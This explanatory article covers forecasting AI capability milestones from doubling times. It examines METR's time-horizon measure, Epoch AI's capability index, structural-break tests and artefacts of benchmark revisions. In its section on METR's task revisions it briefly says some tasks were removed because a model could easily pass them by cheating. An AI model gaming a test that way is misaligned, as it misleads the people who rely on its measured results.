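# Will the pace of AI capability growth fall back? Forecasting with doubling times that may change

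## How milestone dates are read off a doubling time

A doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. To forecast AI progress, forecasters take a measure of what AI models can do, work out how fast it has been doubling, pick a level that would matter if a model reached it, and count the doublings still to go. The milestone date is when those doublings would be complete. Many of these forecasts use a measure that the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in March 2025: the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete.

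### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with tasks that take a person two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with tasks that take 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, the early models would all lie along the bottom, and only the last few points would show a visible trend. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiplications, so the step from two seconds to four is as tall as the step from one hour to two. On this kind of axis, anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line.

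A log-linear fit is the straight line that runs closest to the logarithms of the scores. For METR's measure it has the form

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

where α sets the height of the line and β its slope. The doubling time is log 2 divided by β, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues get 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The fit uses every model in the series, which matters more than it might seem. Someone who simply joined the two ends, GPT-2 and o3, would count 11.7 doublings in a little over six years and arrive at about 193 days. That is too fast for the series as a whole, because o3 sits above the line.

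Progress need not follow a straight line on this scale. METR also tried fitting the models up to March 2025 with a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fit much worse than the exponential, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR also rejects a logistic trend, in which growth starts out exponential and later levels off. It had seen no sign of levelling off, and the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

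### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that METR predicts an AI will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR first needs to know how long tasks take people. The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulator run 30 times faster, and a few tasks take even longer. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks, and its own staff did the shortest ones using a special timer. Together they made more than 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (an average taken on the logarithmic scale). For 21 tasks, METR's researchers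 had to estimate the length instead.

The AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. METR describes this decline, for each model separately, with a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β for each model. β is the steepness of the model's curve and is unrelated to the slope of the trend line above. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

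The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours might have an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 24 minutes. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, that model should also complete about 20% of ten-hour tasks. The two horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, with doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

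METR finally plots each model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced it, and fits the log-linear trend to those points.

On tasks it completes, an AI is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours, as is often assumed. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, although the horizon is often misread as a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

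The human times also need careful interpretation, because METR's professionals start each task without prior context, as a new contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Fitting the curve also requires assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that this assumption fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

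There is also a limit to the horizons METR can measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and long tasks are expensive to build and time. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. In METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

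### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's suite is mostly software work. The research group Epoch AI maintains a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A single benchmark is little use for tracking long trends, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula much like METR's, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope particular to that benchmark. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models that took several of the same tests link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, much as shared exam questions let an examiner compare two classes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)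 reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2.

An ECI score already behaves like a logarithm, so forecasters fit their straight line to the score itself and measure pace in points per year. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports an R² of 0.85 between its capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also reports that capability had risen roughly in a straight line over time. The calculation uses no release dates, so this trend is not built into the method.

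### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a measure stands at a known level today and keeps doubling at a steady pace. After n doublings it stands at 2ⁿ times that level. The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current level, and the date follows:

milestone date = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

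METR chose a threshold of one month, which it counts as 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts at a month's work would be able to found startups, write large software applications and make new scientific discoveries. Second, a new employee takes about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new hire does. METR's tasks cover only software and research, so a one-month horizon on them is a weaker achievement than the one Ngo described.

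An early version of the paper works through an example with o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Its 50% horizon was 39 minutes, and the doubling time in that version was 218 days. A month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or about 257 times 39 minutes. The base-2 logarithm of 257 is almost exactly 8, so the horizon has to double eight times to reach a month. Eight doublings at 218 days each take 4.8 years, which puts the milestone in September 2029.

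If o1's true horizon was half the estimate, reaching the milestone takes one more doubling, which delays it by 218 days, or 0.6 years. If instead the doubling time is twice the estimate, all eight doublings take twice as long and the milestone is delayed by 4.8 years. The table also shows the effect of two larger errors in the starting level in the same example.

| Change to the o1 example | Doublings needed | Years from o1's release |
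|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Starting level half as high | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Starting level a fifth as high (roughly, asking for 80% reliability) | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Starting level a tenth as high | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Doubling time twice as long | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Even a tenfold error in the starting level shifts the milestone date by only two years, less than half the shift from getting the pace wrong by a factor of two. An error in the level shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is, while an error in the pace adds to the shift with every doubling. For a threshold one doubling away, a factor-of-two error in either shifts the date by 218 days. By the eighth doubling, the shift from the error in pace is eight times as large. The choice of doubling time can therefore matter little in a forecast for next year but determine nearly all of a forecast for a distant milestone.

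The past pace of growth is easier to measure than the level. If METR's tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the trend line moves up without tilting much. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would move the date in the o1 example by at most half a year. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, moving the o1 date by about nine months. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to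 stronger people, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

All of this describes the pace over past years, but a forecast needs the pace over future years. Kwa and colleagues put the one-month milestone in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, but that interval assumes the trend continues. They say most of their uncertainty lies outside that interval, in future changes of pace and in how well the tasks represent real work. When they extended only the trend of 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in late 2026 and 2027.

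With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The eight doublings from o1's time horizon to a one-month horizon would take 4.3 years at the slowest pace and 1.9 years at the fastest. The formula works equally well with any of these doubling times, so a forecaster has to choose which one to extend.

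## Telling a change of pace from noise

METR's three doubling times all come from one list of models, and the fits that start later give shorter times. Progress may have sped up, but a later start can also shorten the measured doubling time without any lasting change in pace. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the pace really changed before choosing which doubling time to extend.

A regime change, which statisticians call a structural break, is a lasting change in the slope of a trend at some date. On a logarithmic plot, the scores follow one straight line until that date and a steeper or shallower one afterwards. The doubling time changes to a new value at that date and stays there.

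### What else can look like a regime change

The simplest alternative to a real change of pace is noise. Tests measure ability imperfectly, and some models are better or worse than the trend, so the points on a log plot scatter around the line even if the pace never changes. If the last few happen to land high, a line through only those few is too steep. When releases come at a steady rate, halving the time window used to fit the line makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because the window then has half as many points and they cover half as much time.

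The residuals, the gaps between the scores and a single fitted line, help rule out noise. With pure noise, positive and negative residuals appear in no particular order. If growth was slow and then fast, the residuals tend to be positive at both ends of the series and negative in the middle.

A level shift is a one-off jump in a score, after which the old slope resumes. A log plot shows two parallel lines, the later one higher, and a single line fitted across the jump is steeper than either. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months, but a new technique suddenly quadruples it halfway through a two-year window. A log-linear fit to the whole window gives a doubling time of about 3.7 months. Extrapolating the fit gives eight more doublings in about 30 months, but they would take 56 months if the seven-month pace continues.

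Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter, appears on a log plot as a curve that bends steadily upward. The pace doesn't change on any particular date, but the residuals from a single straight line have the same pattern as after a sudden speed-up, so the two are hard to tell apart with few points. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, a post on LessWrong, found that a smooth quadratic curve fits the logarithms of METR's horizons much better than a straight line. Another post there, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, found that two straight segments with a bend between them also fit better than a single line. The choice matters a great deal for a forecast because after a regime change the forecaster can extend the newest straight line, whereas under superexponential growth even the newest doubling time is too long for next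 year.

If three companies each set a record within a few weeks, the log plot shows a gap and then a steep cluster of points, even if the companies' abilities had been growing steadily. An ordinary fit also gives every model equal weight, so months with more releases count for more. Analysts can avoid this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for each day, which spreads each gain over the gap before it.

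### Testing for a break

The easiest case is one in which the forecaster has a date in mind before looking at the data. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the points and adds up the squared residuals, giving a total S₁. Fitting one line to the points before the date and a separate line to the points after it gives a second total, S₂. This can never be larger than S₁, since two lines can always lie on top of the single one. The test asks whether the improvement is bigger than the extra flexibility would bring anyway:

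F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (n − 2k))

In this formula, n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two (height and slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per added coefficient. The denominator is the remaining scatter divided by the number of points minus the total number of fitted coefficients.

A benchmark of research skill from October 2026 provides a worked example. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Their main score is the compute multiplier: the computing time that the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. Across the 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out, a single line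 through the logarithms leaves 18% of the variation unexplained. Separate lines before and after 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, leave 4%. Putting those rounded shares into the formula gives

F ≈ (0.14 / 2) / (0.04 / 13) ≈ 23

and the unrounded figure is 26.5. With 17 points and a date fixed in advance, noise around an unbroken line would produce an F above 3.8 only 5% of the time.

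Jaffe and Sherburn found 11 December 2025 by searching, though, rather than fixing it in advance. They ran the test at the release date of every model that left at least three models on each side, and kept the date with the largest F. A search is usually unavoidable, because the test loses most of its power when the guessed date is far off. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations whose slope tripled halfway through. The F was 374 at the true date, but only 11 a quarter of the way through the series and 18 three quarters of the way through.

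An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best needs a stricter threshold, because each extra date raises the chance that noise will look like a break. Zivot lists the thresholds that econometricians have worked out for this. For a single coefficient, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 8.85 when the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series.

Even those thresholds are too lenient for short series, since they assume a very large number of observations. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) searched about 50 years of quarterly US output data for a break and got a p-value of 0.008 (the probability of a result at least that strong if there was no break). Hansen then generated many artificial series without a break, ran the same search on each, and counted how often the result was at least as strong. This raised the p-value to 0.106, so the break was no longer significant. Fits to AI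 trends need this kind of simulation, called a bootstrap, even more because they often have fewer than 20 points.

Noise would rarely produce a break as large as the one in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn built 3,000 artificial series without a break from the residuals of the single line, and fewer than one in a thousand produced an F of at least 26.5. They ran the same search on a second score from the same experiments, the performance multiplier, which compares the model's final result with the expert's regardless of how much computing time the model used. The largest F for that score was 7.2, again on 11 December 2025. The p-value would have been about 0.008 if they had named the date beforehand, but it is 0.12 after accounting for the search, so they kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. On these tasks, models suddenly began to need much less computing time to match the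 expert, but there is no good evidence that the quality of their final results began to improve faster. It would take more evidence to conclude that AI progress in general sped up.

A large F can result from a change in height, a change in slope, or both, because two separate lines fit better than one in each case. In Zivot's simulations, a change in height alone gave an F of 377 at the true date, almost the same as the 374 for a change in slope alone. To tell a regime change from a level shift, the forecaster has to compare the slopes. The multiplier in TasteVal doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. When Jaffe and Sherburn ruled out a jump by making the two lines meet at the break, the later doubling time was 2.5 months, which a level shift can't explain.

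### How an uncertain break date widens the estimate

The new doubling time depends on where the new line starts, and the search only estimates that date. Plotting the remaining squared error, S₂, against every candidate date shows how precise that estimate is. A clear break gives a sharp V, while a shallow trough means that many dates fit almost equally well, or that there may be no break.

Hansen gives an example of each. The 1983 fall in the volatility of US growth produced a sharp V, with a 90% interval from the second to the fourth quarter of that year. A possible break in an equation that forecasts growth produced a shallow trough. One method gave an interval from 1979 to 1982 for that break, and another, designed for weaker breaks, gave 1981 to 2011, the end of the data. Even for the volatility break, the second method gave a wide interval, from late 1980 to 1993.

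Many analysts ignore this uncertainty when they publish doubling times. They find the best date for the break, fit a line to the points after it, and report the interval as if they had known the date in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval both ways, resampling their tasks, and the runs within each task, 1,000 times. With the break fixed at 11 December 2025, the 95% interval on the new doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they searched for the break again in every resample, it was 1.7 to 5.0 months, about a third wider. The best break date was 11 December in only 48% of the resamples. In 20% it was the release date of GPT-5.4, whose multiplier was 0.21, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5.2. A line starting there begins later and lower, so it climbs more steeply.

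Eight more doublings of the multiplier would take two years at the central estimate. The interval is 18 to 38 months if the date is fixed. If the date is uncertain, the interval widens to 14 to 40 months, mostly on the fast side.

The old doubling time is much less certain than the new one, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2. But the two intervals do not overlap, and the break remains in most of the checks. The evidence for it is weakest without the two newest models, though 82% of resamples still show a break. The intervals do not account for chance in which models companies released, because every resample uses the same list.

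### Why recent breaks are the hardest to detect

Forecasters care most about a break in the last few months, where the tests are weakest. A line's slope is unreliable until the line has several points spread over some time. Just after a real break, only one or two points lie on the new line, and they look the same as one or two lucky results on the old one. Searching for the break date makes the problem worse, because a line through two or three points can fit them almost perfectly wherever they lie. Analysts therefore usually leave the first and last 15% of observations out of the search, as Hansen recommends. In a series of 20 models, the search then cannot detect a break among the last three.

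Analysts can use some tests to check for a break closer to the end of the sample, but these tests are still limited by how little data follows the break. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, showed that such a test can detect a break if the analyst picks a candidate date close to the true one, though sometimes only with large samples. For any fixed candidate date, the chance of detection falls as the true break moves towards the end.

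Economists had this trouble with US productivity, which began to grow faster around 1995. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) traces how long they took to agree that it had. In 1998, economists using standard tests still attributed the improvement to the business cycle. A study of data up to late 1998 concluded that it was too early to say whether the long slowdown had ended. Professional forecasters barely changed their long-run estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000.

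Even as more data arrive, an estimate of whether growth has slowed can swing back and forth rather than move steadily toward the truth. The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model, described by van Norden, that estimates the probability that US productivity was in a slow-growth state. Its estimate for the first quarter of 2006 was well under 10% when calculated in September 2006, well over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% fifteen months after that. Statistical agencies had revised their figures in the meantime, and data from each new quarter also changed the estimates for earlier ones.

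AI capability data arrive faster than productivity data, so forecasters might spot a break sooner. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial histories in which the rate of improvement doubled at a known date. A typical history had 30 benchmarks and 600 models over ten years, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They hid the models' true abilities, estimated them from the benchmark scores, and fitted a line with one bend at whatever date fitted best. They counted an acceleration if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

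With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, this method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

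That speed comes with many false alarms. In histories with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. Much of the reason is probably that the rule uses only the ratio of the two slopes and does not raise its threshold to allow for the search over dates. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a 38% false positive rate would mean that an alarm multiplied the odds of a real one by only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues suggest using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

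When applied to real models, the method put the best-fitting bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, on a scale where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.55 units. The ratio is 1.95, just below the twofold threshold for a detection, so the change did not count as one. The small shortfall matters little, because the threshold is a round number. Adding sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the bend to mid-2024. METR's horizons show a similar change, from a doubling time of seven months to one of four, a ratio of 1.75. This agreement in size and date is better evidence for a real speed-up than whether the ratio falls just above or just below the threshold.

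### Judging curves by what they predict

Tests for a break check whether two lines fit the data better than one. To compare two lines with a smooth upward curve, a forecaster needs a separate method that can rank different shapes.

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the ranking has to charge for flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a formula:

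BIC = n × ln(S / n) + p × ln(n)

S is the sum of squared residuals, n is the number of points and p is the number of quantities the analyst estimates. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. Going from one line to two with an unknown break date means estimating three more quantities, which are a height, a slope and the date. With 17 points, this adds 3 × ln(17), or 8.5, to the value, so the second line has to reduce the squared error by at least 39% to be chosen. A single smooth bend adds only one quantity, so a smaller reduction is enough.

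BIC still evaluates a curve on the data used to fit it. A more direct check is to fit the curve to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. If the pace never changed, the errors should average out to zero. After a speed-up, a line fitted to the earlier data predicts scores that are too low.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by their predictions on four measures of capability. Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. The other two were indices that Epoch AI built with statistical models much like the one behind ECI. One covers mathematics and combines results on individual questions from several tests, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of a US school competition. The other is based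 on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

In the formulas below, y is the score (on a logarithmic scale for all four measures), t is years since the first model, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Differs between the two kinds of model |
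| Piecewise line | One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Shortens, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Shortens as the pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps shortening, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Halves at regular intervals |
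| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches zero at a finite date, t₀ |

Developers train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's horizons, it fitted every curve to the models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The first cutoff was later for the other measures (June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML), so that every curve had at least four or five points to fit. The main score was the typical size of the error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between making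 it long enough to test forecasting and fitting it within the short history available.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the record on each day, with one holding it flat until the next record and the other drawing a straight line between records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four, so bunched releases do not explain the result.

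On ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, growth since 2023 was clearly faster at the end of the period than a single line would imply. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. By this account, a level shift and a regime change happened together. A forecaster should extend the steeper slope but not the jump, which happened only once. A line fitted across late 2024 exaggerates the pace because it treats the jump as part of the slope. Fitting a line to the reasoning models alone avoids this.

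The jump may also explain why fits with a single bend tend to place the bend in spring 2024, months before there were any reasoning models to cause it. The two segments in such a fit have to meet, so the fit can only approximate a sudden jump by starting to climb more steeply before the jump happens.

The evidence that growth sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of speed-up. Epoch AI tested each ranking of the curves by repeating it with one model, or a tenth of the days, left out at a time. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these repeats counted as one of the best. On each measure, several upward-bending curves qualified, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. Those curves agree fairly well over the past few years but then diverge quickly, with one settling into a steady new doubling time and another having a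 doubling time that falls to zero.

Even the label on the winning curve is approximate, because splitting models into two kinds can't separate the effects of several changes developers made over the same few months. They began training with more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more computing power on each answer.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. The pace may in fact have stayed steady, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to estimate the old slope precisely, so an acceleration of the size found elsewhere could have gone undetected.

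The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up less, or not at all.

The three measures are also not independent evidence. The mathematics index and ECI share some data, because FrontierMath and other tests in the index also feed into ECI. ECI and METR's horizons overlap less, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the same measurement flaw could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both, because people design benchmarks with the current models in mind.

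## Changes in the test that look like changes in pace

If a change to the test affects older and newer models differently, the measured doubling time can change even though the models stay the same. METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks had this effect.

### New tasks, same models

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated new horizons for 14 of its 33 models, including these:

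| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The horizons of the oldest models fell and those of the newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. METR retested fewer models than it had before, so the old and new fits use slightly different sets of models, but the doubling time also falls when the same models are compared. The first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out 986 days apart. Their horizons are 5.7 doublings apart on the old test, or one doubling every 172 days, and 6.5 on the new one, or one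 every 151 days.

A forecaster who attributed the fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days to faster AI progress would have moved the expected date of a milestone eight doublings away about nine months earlier. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the suite now measures a slightly different trend.

The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days. This is less reassuring than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks, and those three models set the early end of the trend line.

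### A range of tasks that are about equally hard

In an October 2026 reanalysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. They used a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty for AI, and the curve is close to a straight line outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart gives both steps the same height.

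This could make steady progress look uneven. The range from 2 to 30 minutes contains 3.9 doublings. Suppose models improve at a constant pace that normally doubles the horizon every seven months, but difficulty rises only a quarter as fast with task length in this range. The horizon would cross the range in about 7 months instead of 27. The measured doubling time would drop below two months, then return to seven once the horizon passed 30 minutes.

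Models were also crossing the flat range around the time the measured pace picked up. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December 2024. This timing is consistent with the speed-up of 2024 being an artefact, but it does not prove that it was one or that a slowdown must follow.

Fithian and Nguyen do not draw that conclusion. They write that they are not challenging the exponential growth, and one of their results is evidence against the idea. Their statistical model gives each AI an ability score before any conversion into human time. Once rescaled, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line method uses each model's results across the whole suite, so a flat range in the middle barely affects it. In effect, METR's chart plots ability, with labels in minutes that are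 misleading between 2 and 30. If the published horizons sped up, the ability scores did too, so the flat range can't be the explanation. Horizons corrected with the spline, by contrast, should show an exaggerated burst of growth as models cross the flat range.

### Errors in the human times

The November 2026 robustness check by ErnestScribbler kept the same tasks and varied the human times. One variation counted failed human attempts as well as successful ones, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the newest model had gained the full 47% and the oldest only 28%, total growth between them would have increased by only a fifth of a doubling. This helps explain why doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while METR's change of tasks had shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

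Errors that grow with task length could matter more. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In a January 2026 note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa argues that the long-run doubling time is still reliable because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But he also relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that consistently wrong estimates for the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

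An error in one model's horizon distorts the doubling time more when the estimation window is short, as the new horizons in the table show. Suppose inflated estimates made Claude Opus 4.5's horizon 50% too long. Correcting the error would lengthen the doubling time measured from the first GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, by a tenth, from 151 days to 166. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, the doubling time would lengthen by a third, from 113 days to 149.

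### Near the top of the test

Estimates become less reliable as models' time horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the suite, none of which exceeds 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, only a few results determine its 50% horizon, and the fitted curve has to extend past the data. This is why METR warns about measurements above 16 hours.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, the longest at the time. Alexander Barry, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), recalculated it without the publicly available tasks, and it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic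 told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine.

Several other problems lengthen the newest models' horizons most. That month, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In addition, when estimates of task length are noisy, METR's longest estimates tend to be too high. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible. It makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

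These errors make the end of the trend too steep. Cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three quarters of a doubling, which is just over two months of growth at one doubling every 89 days. Errors of that size could seriously distort a line through the last four or five models, but they are too small to turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one over several years.

A suite with longer tasks would reduce the problem at the top, but it could also change the measured pace again. Fithian and Nguyen point out that difficulty for AI need not keep rising with the time a task takes humans as it has so far. Horizons could rise quickly from one day to one week if tasks in that range turn out to be about equally hard for AI, or appear to stall if difficulty rises steeply there.

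### The 50% and 80% horizons

In METR's original study, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about ten times as long, at roughly 12 hours compared with 70 minutes. This looks as if models were taking on longer tasks without a matching gain in reliability. If so, a forecast of when models can do tasks dependably would need a longer doubling time than METR's headline figure.

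However, METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them depends only on the curve's steepness, β:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is 5 times the 80% horizon when the curve's slope, β, is 0.86, and 10 times when β is 0.6. Because the formula treats failures on very easy tasks as almost impossible, a few of them are enough to flatten the curve and widen this gap.

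Barry tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Together, these changes brought the ratio back into the old range. Barry also tried giving all models the same steepness. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative, including METR's, and it gives every model the same ratio, about 5. So there is no good evidence that the two horizons have diverged, although a modest divergence could go undetected in a suite this small.

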